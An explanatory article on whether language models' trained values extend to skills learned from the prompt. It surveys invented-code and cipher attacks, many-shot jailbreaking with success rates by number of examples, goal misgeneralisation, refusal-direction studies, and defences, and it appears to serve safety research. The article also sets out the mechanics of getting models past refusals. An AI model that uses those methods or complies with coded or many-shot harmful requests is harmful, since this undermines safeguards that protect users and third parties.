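# Do trained values govern skills a model has just learned in context?

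## What it means for values to cover a newly learned skill

Developers train large language models to be useful and to keep to certain standards, such as refusing harmful requests, not flattering the user, and respecting limits on their authority. These dispositions are a model's trained values. After training, a model can still learn a new code, tool or task from material in its prompt, within minutes and with no change to the model itself. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the trained values also govern what a model does with such a skill. The answer matters because developers cannot train a model on a code that nobody has invented yet.

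Suppose a user invents a code in which made-up words stand for English ones, and puts thirty coded sentences and their translations into the prompt. The user then asks for a few sums in the code, such as seven plus five, and the model answers correctly in the code, which suggests that it can read coded requests. Next, the user asks in the code for a message that would humiliate a classmate. The model would decline the same request in English. Whether it declines the coded one depends on what exactly training tied the refusal to.

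### Where skills and values come from

A model gets much of its ability from pretraining. In this stage, developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well across an enormous body of writing and code. Safety training comes later and also changes the weights, but it covers a much narrower range of material. Developers show the model sample conversations and reward it according to human or automated ratings of its answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones.

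In-context learning is learning from material in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ways of measuring it. A researcher can give the model several worked examples of a task, called "shots", and test it on the next one, or can compare how well the model predicts text late in a long passage with how well it predicts text near the start. They attribute much of the ability to components called induction heads. An induction head detects an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This works for any pair of tokens, including invented symbols. Their evidence is causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. *In-Context Learning*, a survey for alignment researchers, finds no consensus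 on the mechanism. The model may be recognising a task it met in pretraining, or it may be running something like a learning algorithm on the examples.

Only learning of the latter sort produces a newly learned skill in the strict sense, one that the model can use only because of what is in its current context. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, found a harmless way to separate the two. They swapped a share of the tokens in product reviews for unrelated ones and asked models whether each review was positive. In one condition, a given token always got the same substitute, so a model could in principle work out the code from the examples. In the other, the substitute changed at random every time, so there was no code to learn. Models could use the untouched words to guess in both conditions, so the difference in scores measures learning. The gains were modest. With 20 examples,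 the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on the consistent code and 64.7% on the random one; with 50 examples, it scored 82.6% and 72.5%. Newer models do much better. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, got Google's Gemini 3 Flash to do ordinary tasks nearly as well through a letter code as in plain English, using only examples in the prompt.

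### Measuring skill and conduct separately

Li and colleagues also supply the measures that this subject needs. Task utility is how well a model performs ordinary tasks, which in their experiments were science questions, mathematical word problems and a broad test of knowledge. The alignment failure rate is the share of test items on which the model acts against its trained values, for example by fulfilling a harmful request. They take each measure twice, on plain input and again through the code, and they decode the coded answers before scoring so that the same standard applies to both. That gives four numbers:

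| | Plain input | Through the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility | U<sub>o</sub> | U<sub>t</sub> |
| Alignment failure rate | A<sub>o</sub> | A<sub>t</sub> |

If ability and values both carried over, U<sub>t</sub> would stay close to U<sub>o</sub> and A<sub>t</sub> close to A<sub>o</sub>. In an alignment-utility gap, utility carries over but A<sub>t</sub> rises well above A<sub>o</sub>. The two measures do not share a scale (a ten-point drop in accuracy is not equivalent to a ten-point rise in harmful answers), so it is more useful to compare how far each one moves.

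The failure rate alone can be very misleading. Before OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had learned the code, it fulfilled none of the 100 harmful requests in plain English or in the code, so by that measure it was perfectly safe in both. But on three tests of ordinary tasks, it scored between 79% and 91% in English and zero in the code. It had not refused the harmful requests in the code, because it had not understood them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had dealt with the same problem by labelling such outcomes "unclear" and counting them separately from refusals.

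Results on plain input also matter, because a model that already complies with most harmful requests in English has little refusal behavior to carry over to a code, so its failures there don't show how far values extend. Good task utility doesn't prove that the model understood the request at issue either, since it might follow coded arithmetic perfectly and miss the one coded word that makes a message cruel.

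### Meanings or familiar inputs

One hypothesis is that trained values attach to meanings. The model would then refuse based on what it understands a request to mean, whatever form the request takes, so its values would cover anything it can understand. A model that has just worked out a code would decline the humiliating message without further training, and its failure rate through the code would stay near the plain-input level as its utility rose.

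The rival hypothesis ties values to the kinds of input that safety training contained, such as requests in ordinary English. Under this hypothesis, a request in a new code lacks the familiar features that would trigger a refusal, so the failure rate rises as soon as the model becomes competent enough to do harm. Many intermediate positions are possible, and a model could well be closer to one hypothesis for some values than for others.

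Standard safety tests cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. In those tests, as in training, harmful meaning nearly always comes in familiar wording, so a model that responds to either the meaning or the wording will pass. Testing a newly learned skill separates the two, because the harmful meaning then comes in unfamiliar wording.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, offers a clear, small-scale example of this ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had kept its skill without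 pursuing the goal its designers intended. They call this goal misgeneralisation. It requires training varied enough to produce a robust skill, and some stand-in for the goal that matches it in training but not later. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. That is encouraging, though it helped that the designers knew which two features to separate.

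Wei and colleagues diagnosed a problem in the strongest chatbots of 2023 similar to the game-playing agent's. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that safety training never covered. When a request calls on one of those abilities, the model may respond without its usual restraint. They called this mismatched generalisation. They doubted that larger models would fix it, and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Most of the encodings they studied had probably appeared in pretraining data. An invented code is a harder case because neither pretraining nor safety training covered it.

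A broader version of the dispute concerns AI systems far more capable than any of these. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, and a system tends to move towards them as it improves. Soares calls this an attractor well. The system's goals can still vary, and nothing comparable pulls them towards what its developers want. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy food and sex and invented condoms. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over more than it helps acting in line with human values.

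Millidge (2024) takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, arguing that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The reward models that developers use to score a system's answers are often small additions to a much larger network, and they work fairly well. The text that models learn from is full of human values, so models learn to understand them in pretraining with almost no extra work. A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, but that doesn't help an agent that has to get something done. Young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. Millidge does not claim that this solves alignment. A system that optimises hard against a reward model may find the reward model's weak points, and how training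 instils values is still only partly understood.

Millidge and Soares are partly answering different questions. Millidge's evidence mostly concerns whether a system can tell good from bad. Soares expects capable systems to manage that, but denies that good answers to moral questions are much evidence of how a system will act. The model has to recognise the coded request as cruel and then act on that recognition. Millidge gives a decent reason to expect a model to recognise cruelty in whatever it can read, but this doesn't establish that it will act accordingly. Soares's argument is also limited here, because it relies heavily on a single historical case and concerns what happens when a system's general abilities leap ahead, and learning one code in a prompt is not such a leap. There is still little direct evidence on this wider dispute. In OpenAI's recent study *How far does alignment midtraining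 generalize?*, extra training on documents chosen to shape a model's values changed its behaviour on tests close to those documents but made no substantial difference on more realistic chat and agent tests.

### Failures that look alike from outside

If the model writes the humiliating message, it could be for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The model may have detected that the request was cruel and complied anyway, so the value was present but had no effect. It may have followed the code well enough to carry out the instruction without triggering whatever normally marks a request as harmful. Or the prompt may have changed the value itself, as a long enough run of examples can.

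A change of values is the easiest of these to check from outside the model. If the context has changed what the model is disposed to do, the model should also mishandle plain English requests in that context. Li and colleagues test plain input again after a model has learned their code, because learning it may have changed the model's ordinary behaviour.

To tell whether a value had no effect or the model failed to notice that it applied, researchers have to look inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as they processed harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of instruction gave a single direction in activation space, which is the original form of the refusal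 signal. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made models comply with harmful requests.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts how later researchers replaced the single direction with families of directions that can each produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". They also found that models fulfilled some requests they had internally marked as harmful, which is an example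 of a value that is present in a model but has no effect on its behavior.

There is also evidence that models can fail to notice harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that the refusal signal points in nearly the same direction across languages, which fits the idea that values attach to meanings. But outside English, the models often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly, so the signal was weak when it should have been strong. The models had already learned these languages in pretraining, at least to some degree, and it is less clear that the same mechanism responds to a code a model has just learned in context. Li and colleagues leave open whether a model translates such a code internally, in which case its usual sense of harm could apply, or learns a shallower mapping that is only weakly connected to its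 values.

Most of this research counts refusals because they are easy to count, but refusal is only a proxy for values. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some were harmful, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model could not do. The signals for these sets pointed in clearly different directions but shared a common core, and strengthening any of them raised refusals of every kind. So a model may refuse a coded request because it cannot read it. Other values hardly involve refusal. If a model corrects a user's mistaken claim in English but agrees with the same claim in the code, it has failed to carry a value across, even though it had nothing to refuse.

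## Hundreds of examples in the prompt

Learning from a prompt can work against trained values even when the model has no new code or tool to master. If the prompt contains many examples of an assistant doing things that safety training discourages, the model may do the same. The requests are in plain English, and the model would decline them if they came alone, so its values clearly apply. The open question is how well those values hold up when the examples favour the opposite behaviour.

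Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured this on leading models of the time: Claude 2.0 from the AI company Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the much smaller Mistral 7B. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards.) They looked at three kinds of unwanted behaviour: fulfilling requests that break AI companies' usage policies, answering yes-or-no questions as a psychopath or narcissist might, and insulting users who had asked something innocent. On the first kind, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at these rates:

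| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

In Anil and colleagues' summary, the examples had no effect at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. "Consistently" here means on every type of request, not on every individual request. The number needed depended heavily on the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted more than half of users after about 8 examples, and all five models gave psychopathic answers almost every time after about 128.

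### A power law over shots

Counting harmful answers is not very informative when they are rare. A model that gives none in 500 attempts might give one in a thousand or one in a billion. So Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers, and took the negative logarithm, which is high when an answer is improbable. On average, it fell with the number of shots *n* along a power law:

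−log *P* = *C n*<sup>−*a*</sup> + *K*

*C*, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, determines how high the curve starts. The exponent *a* determines how fast the curve falls as shots are added. *K* is the floor that the curve approaches. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a larger exponent makes it steeper.

Suppose *C* is 8, *a* is 0.5 and *K* is zero, and the harmful answer is a single word. After one example, the negative log-probability is 8, so the model gives the harmful answer about once in 3,000 attempts. After 64 examples it is 1, which is a probability of 37%. Now suppose more safety training doubles *C* to 16. After one example, the model gives the harmful answer about once in 9 million attempts. The probability still reaches 37%, but only after 256 examples instead of 64. In general, doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples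 needed to reach a given probability by 2<sup>1/*a*</sup>, which is 4 here.

Changing the exponent or the floor, *K*, would protect more. If training left *C* at 8 but halved the exponent, the probability would reach 37% only after 4,096 examples, and with an exponent of zero, further examples would have no effect. With *K* at 3, the probability could never exceed about 5%, however many examples the prompt contained.

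A delay could be enough if the examples needed would no longer fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The longest runs in the table took up nearly 70,000 tokens, so a fourfold delay would raise that to about 280,000. Some models could already take in more than that in April 2024, when Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the research for general readers, put the largest windows at a million tokens or more.

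The law describes trends better than it predicts failure rates. For a long answer, it tracks the probability of one exact text, but a model can comply in many other words. With 64 examples in the prompt, the negative log-probabilities for usage-policy requests were still in the hundreds, yet Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in three of the four categories.

### What the examples teach

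Anil and colleagues also found power laws when they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six sets of ordinary questions, including logic puzzles and trivia. They suggest that the same mechanism underlies both harmful and harmless learning. If so, it would be hard to stop a model from learning bad conduct from its prompt without also making it worse at learning useful things. This worry is reasonable, but the matching curves are fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism because power laws arise easily. A toy model in the same paper produces one just by averaging information over the examples. Bayesian accounts offer another explanation for the curves, in which each example is evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking.

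Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples to change their behaviour. If this held generally, every improvement in learning from context would also make values easier to override, and safety training would have to improve just to compensate. But for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with an exponent that does not depend on model size fitted the results well on school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, though not on the psychopathy questions.

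Examples on other topics also had to be varied to work. When the final request was deceptive, a long run of discriminatory examples had no effect, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as deceptive examples did. If the model were only learning that the assistant complies, the discriminatory examples should have worked too. Instead, it seems to generalise little from one kind of bad behaviour, but to infer from several kinds that the assistant has no scruples at all. In most categories, mixed examples worked less well than examples on the same topic as the request, though adding more of them made them more effective.

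Examples on one narrow topic can change how some recent models answer questions on other topics. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant recommending reckless investments, then asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher than when the model read the same advice as documents to consult. With dangerous advice about extreme sports, the difference was 32 points. The difference remained almost as large after the researchers dropped every question that touched on money, physical risk, medicine or crime. Grok 4.1, from xAI, showed a gap of 11 points on the financial advice, and several other leading and open models showed none.

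This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 finding, since the final questions here were harmless, while the earlier ones were harmful. But it means developers can't count on narrow examples having narrow effects. The bad advice changed Gemini's conduct when it was presented as an assistant's own behaviour. When the same advice was presented in documents, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1%.

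### Training that delayed the effect

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during supervised training, in which the model imitates good answers, and during reinforcement learning. Both methods shifted the intercept, making harmful answers much less likely after few or no examples, but neither reduced the exponent, so each further example raised the likelihood of a harmful answer by as much as it had before training.

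The researchers then trained models directly against the problem, using runs of up to 10 examples, many of them harmful, followed by a good answer. They tested the models on runs of up to 30 examples. The intercept moved again, but the exponent stayed about the same and the floor did not shift noticeably. In the reinforcement learning experiment, they used such runs for up to half of the training prompts and got much the same result.

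In the supervised experiment, after enough training, examples of good behaviour no longer made good answers more likely, apparently because the model had already learned to give them. Examples of bad behaviour still had their usual effect. The training had improved the model's default behaviour without reducing how readily it learned different behaviour from the prompt. Anthropic wrote in its summary that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

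One change to the prompt worked much better. With 205 harmful examples and no defence, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 61% of the time. A written warning that the question might be a trick, placed before and after the user's text, cut this to 2%. Twenty examples of the model refusing harmful requests, placed at the beginning, cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary tasks. But its success suggests that the harmful examples had not wiped out the model's values, since a short warning would be unlikely to restore them.

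### A flatter slope in a smaller model

A year later, one of the original researchers reported a different result from training. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary chats, and others contained long runs of an assistant behaving badly, after which the real assistant answered properly. Training made the slope much flatter on all four test sets, and on three it no longer went downward.

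After 48 insulting examples, the original model gave an acceptable answer 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges scored it. The trained model did so at least 97% of the time. On three sets of harmful requests, training raised the share of acceptable answers from 54–79% to at least 96%.

The model also kept its ability to learn from context. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on a small puzzle that matched strings of ones and zeros with strings of the words "evens" and "odds". Without instructions, the model had to work out the rule from the examples, and it did so as well as before. The training mixture had included a few number-sequence puzzles to protect this ability. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests, though the judges preferred the original model's style in long friendly conversations. The puzzle result is good evidence that a model can resist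 bad examples without learning less from examples in general, although one puzzle is a narrow test of a broad ability.

The two sets of training experiments differed in several ways:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Examples per prompt in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Examples per prompt in tests | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
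| Context window | Room for at least 70,000 tokens in Claude 2.0 | 8,192 tokens |
| Effect on the exponent | Little or none | Much smaller, often zero |

The amount of training is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The supervised runs on the Claude model used up to about a billion tokens, while 4,000 conversations in a window of 8,192 tokens come to 33 million at most. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of their data. In half of their harmful runs, the speaker labels differed from the model's usual ones, and they report that without such material the training did not generalise beyond its own examples. That would fit the broader pattern of varied training helping a model learn a rule that applies to new cases.

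The length of the training examples may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues tested their models on runs of examples three times as long as any in the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the lengths they had trained on, so their model may have learned to resist only runs of familiar length. Their own projections are consistent with this. On one set of harmful requests, the curve still sloped downwards, and they estimated that failures would begin at around 256 examples, roughly four times what the model's window could hold. For that set, the training may have greatly delayed failures rather than prevented them. They reply that developers could train on longer runs. To settle the matter, someone would have to train a model with a long context window on a few dozen examples at a time and test it on several hundred.

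Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, resisted some of the relabelled examples only because it couldn't follow the unfamiliar labels. If so, a stronger model would have followed them, and some of the original model's apparent safety was due to limited ability.

### A single refusal at the end

If a warning can undo most of the effect of 205 examples, one well-placed example might too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added a fixed harmful request and a refusal to the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2%. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already much more resistant, the rate fell from about 10% to about 4%. The defence still worked with as many as 256 harmful examples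 in tests on four models, and it had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks. Llama also refused harmless requests about as often as before, so the added refusal had not just made it decline everything.

The undefended rates are somewhat uncertain. For the small model Qwen2.5 7B, the paper gives 39.5% at 32 examples in one place, but in another it describes a rise from 22% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The defended rate of 3.5% is far below either figure.

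The refusal's position mattered a great deal. Llama still gave harmful answers 58% of the time when the same refusal came at the start of the prompt, and 42.5% of the time when it came in the middle. This probably helps explain the puzzle in the 2024 results. The twenty refusals that barely helped Claude 2.0 all came at the start, while the warning that worked so well appeared at both ends.

Chen and colleagues also looked at activations inside Llama and Qwen. They fixed one harmful request and added harmful examples before it. As they went from 1 example to 16, the model's internal representation of the request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They defined these regions by the overall difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which could reflect the model's judgement of harm, its readiness to refuse, or both. Zhao and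 colleagues found that models represent the two separately, so the shift alone doesn't show that the model stopped recognising the request as harmful. It may only have become less ready to refuse.

They propose that each example acts like a tiny step of training whose effects last only as long as the prompt. Twenty or thirty harmful steps would then add up, and one refusal could cancel them because safety training has made refusals especially powerful. The derivation relies on an approximation that holds when the steps are small. It also treats the total effect as a sum, which doesn't explain why the same refusal works so much better at the end than at the start.

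### Models of 2026

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to harmful examples. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open models with up to 128 examples and 1,404 harmful requests. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 32B and the older Llama 3.1 8B all complied more often as the share of harmful examples grew. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with about 10% of the requests when given no examples, and its rate stayed low and hardly changed throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist long series of harmful examples, and its reasoning before it answers may also help.

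GPT-OSS-20B has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and is much harder to sway. The large commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested were also far more resistant than Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues found that larger models within one family learn bad conduct faster, but differences in training can evidently outweigh this tendency. It is harder to say whether the resistant models have a smaller exponent or just a very high intercept, because these later studies mostly report failure rates at a limited range of lengths.

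Here too, recent examples had more influence than earlier ones. When Dai and Patel placed harmless examples between the harmful ones and the final request, Gemma's compliance rate was 35 points lower than when the harmful examples came last. The rate was about 19 points lower for Llama and about 13 points lower for OLMo.

They also tested whether models pick up a harmless habit and a harmful one together. In one test, every answer in the examples began with "Answer:". Llama copied this opening in 87% of the cases where it refused the final request, so it had learned the format from the prompt but still acted on its trained values. Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused, so its refusals seem to override whatever else it has learned from the examples. The trained value survives in-context learning in both cases, but counting refusals alone would not show this difference between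 the models.

Experimenters normally teach a model a code with a long run of harmless examples, in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests, so the effect of such examples is the most useful result for understanding newly learned skills. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with a harmful request. It had no clear effect on OLMo and very slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B.

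This seems to depend on how developers train a model. Dai and Patel tested earlier versions of OLMo, saved at different stages of training. After supervised training alone, harmless examples did make the model more willing to fulfil harmful requests, as if it had learned helpfulness as a single habit. The effect disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Li and colleagues' second test, given in plain English after the model has learned their code, would detect this kind of increase in willingness.

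## What safety training changes, on a Bayesian account

Examples in a prompt may change a model's behaviour because they are evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing. In pretraining, the model learned to predict many kinds of text, including helpful advice and vicious insults. A prompt full of cruel answers looks like a document in which the next answer will also be cruel. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, determines how much each example should change the probability that the text is of a particular kind.

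If models work roughly like this, safety training could work in two ways. It could lower the model's prior for bad conduct, which is the probability the model gives it before reading any examples. Or it could weaken the model's knowledge of what bad conduct looks like, leaving less for the examples to bring out. The difference matters because enough examples can overcome even a tiny prior. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a formula and used it to investigate which of these changes training makes.

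### The law for two tasks

Suppose the model is choosing between an unwanted behaviour, with prior ρ, and an acceptable alternative, with prior 1 − ρ. Each example in the prompt has probability *p* if the unwanted behaviour correctly describes the text, and probability *q* if the alternative does. The probabilities *p* and *q* represent what the model knows about each task.

Before any examples, the odds on the unwanted behaviour are ρ/(1 − ρ). Each example multiplies them by *p*/*q*. If the examples are independent and identical, the odds after *n* of them are

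ρ/(1 − ρ) × (*p*/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To predict the next example, the model averages *p* and *q*, weighting each by how probable its task now is. That gives

*P*(next example) = [ρ*p*<sup>*n*+1</sup> + (1 − ρ)*q*<sup>*n*+1</sup>] / [ρ*p*<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − ρ)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>]

Real examples contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replace *n* with *Kn* in the formula, where *K* is a learning-efficiency coefficient that they estimate from the data. If *K* is 0.5, the model needs two examples to learn what the basic formula would have it learn from one. The model reaches even odds between the two tasks when

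*n* = log[(1 − ρ)/ρ] / [*K* log(*p*/*q*)]

The prior appears only inside a logarithm, so large cuts to it have small effects. In an invented case, let *p* be 0.9, *q* be 0.3 and *K* be 1, so that each example triples the odds. With a prior of 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and are even after 2 examples. Cutting the prior to one in a million raises the number of examples needed for even odds to only about 13. After 20 examples, the model gives the next bad example a probability of about 90% with either prior.

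Other changes to the same invented model have different effects:

| Change | Examples to reach even odds | Highest probability of the next bad example |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior 0.1) | 2 | 90% |
| Prior cut to one in a million | About 13 | 90% |
| *K* cut to 0.1 | 20 | 90% |
| *p* cut to 0.4 | About 8 | 40% |

Only the last change, which reduces the model's knowledge of the behaviour, lowers the ceiling. If *p* fell to *q*, the examples would provide no evidence, and the model's belief would never change.

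The same arithmetic gives a prediction for newly learned skills. Suppose a prompt teaches a model an invented code through sums and translations. A scrupulous assistant and an unscrupulous one would do these tasks equally well, so the examples shouldn't change the model's belief about its own character. If the model then fulfils harmful requests in the code, a change in that belief is a poor explanation. It is more likely that coded requests don't trigger the model's values.

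### Small networks with known tasks

Arora and colleagues tested the law in a setting where they knew the right answers. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of symbols from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols. Each process served as a task, and the network had to infer which one had produced the strings in its context. Networks with 3 to 16 layers could do this, but those with one or two could not. All five processes were equally common in the training data, and the priors the researchers recovered with the formula were roughly equal too, which supports interpreting the fitted numbers as priors.

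The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on strings from one process, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on good answers. Small amounts of this training greatly changed the prior but barely changed the networks' knowledge of each process. The prior shifted abruptly, and larger networks needed more training before it did. With enough fine-tuning, the networks also got worse at predicting the other four processes, even after reading examples of them, so the training had begun to erode their knowledge too. This erosion began after about the same amount of training in networks of every size.

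An earlier design exaggerated the effect of size. Every network made the same number of passes through the data, so the small ones had not finished learning when fine-tuning began, and their knowledge seemed to fade much faster. The results above come from networks all trained with about the same amount of computation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, had broader effects. It lowered the per-example probabilities for all five processes, including the one it was meant to favour. DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and dispreferred outputs, so both can become less likely as long as the dispreferred one falls further. DPO also changed the learning curves, and every formula the researchers tried fitted them less well. Developers have often used DPO on real chatbots, so this is a substantial exception to the idea that safety training changes only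 the prior.

### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues came closest to studying real safety training when they compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Base is the model as pretraining left it, and Instruct is the version Meta tuned to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. They gave both versions long runs of examples from three personality tests (for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), two ordinary reasoning tests, and HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

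The instruct model had a lower prior for all four unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the belief in each one still rose to its maximum. The researchers took this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

The fitted values in their appendix don't support the second half of that claim:

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 |
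| *p*, personality tests | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| *K*, harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| *K*, personality tests | 0.109 to 0.160 | 0.026 to 0.067 |

For harmful requests, instruction tuning cut the ceiling by more than half, a protection that a lower prior can't provide. On the personality tests, the ceiling rose, perhaps because the Instruct model is better at giving a clean yes or no. The changes in *K* are harder to interpret because the speed at which the odds move depends on *K* multiplied by log(*p*/*q*), and the appendix lists no values of *q*.

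The numbers for harmful requests are also the least reliable. They measure the probability of one fixed opening phrase that signals compliance, not of a whole harmful answer. The fitted curve's typical error on these requests was about 19% of the average probability for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and over 100% for the small model Gemma 2B. On the personality tests, the error for the Llama model was about 2%. So the experiment gives decent evidence that instruction tuning lowers the prior for bad conduct, but very little evidence that it changes nothing else.

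### A theorem about misaligning prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved a more general result along these lines. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, *P*<sub>−</sub>, and a well-behaved one, *P*<sub>+</sub>:

*P* = α*P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>+</sub>

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt, so it plays the part of ρ. Each sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

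- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The ill-behaved component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The components stay distinguishable. However much text *P*<sub>−</sub> has already produced, its next sentence is more probable under *P*<sub>−</sub> than under *P*<sub>+</sub>, by more than β on average, measured in logarithms.

Under these assumptions, for any small number ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

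(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

As in Arora and colleagues' law, the prior affects the result only through its logarithm. If α is one in a million, β is log 3 (to match the invented example above), and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 16 sentences.

For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts the prior between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. But they estimated β at 5 to 20, so a few sentences would be enough to overcome that prior. In their experiment on a chat version of Llama 2, the two estimates implied about three sentences, close to the number actually needed. These figures are rough because nobody can extract the components from a real model, so the researchers substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly for *P*<sub>−</sub>.

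Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of safety training, makes bad conduct rarer but also makes each instance of it stronger evidence. A well-trained assistant almost never insults anyone, so an insult in its own previous answer is strong evidence that the text is not from such an assistant. If β rises fivefold, the prior has to fall from one in a hundred to one in ten billion to keep the main term of the formula unchanged.

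Several common defences only lengthen the prompt that the theorem requires. A fixed opening instruction to behave well increases the required length roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's good replies also count as evidence, so a user has to supply enough evidence to outweigh them. Generating *N* answers and choosing the best adds only log *N* inside the brackets.

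The mixture assumption is easy to accept because any collection of texts can be divided into better and worse sources. The stronger assumptions are that one component behaves badly after every possible prompt and that the two components never become hard to tell apart. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long harmful answer.

### Ways around the theorem

No prompt could elicit a behaviour that had zero probability, but the usual training methods don't reduce probabilities to zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a 2022 paper, analyses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of such training is the original model with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled. A low reward therefore makes an output less likely but, as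 long as the reward is finite, doesn't rule it out.

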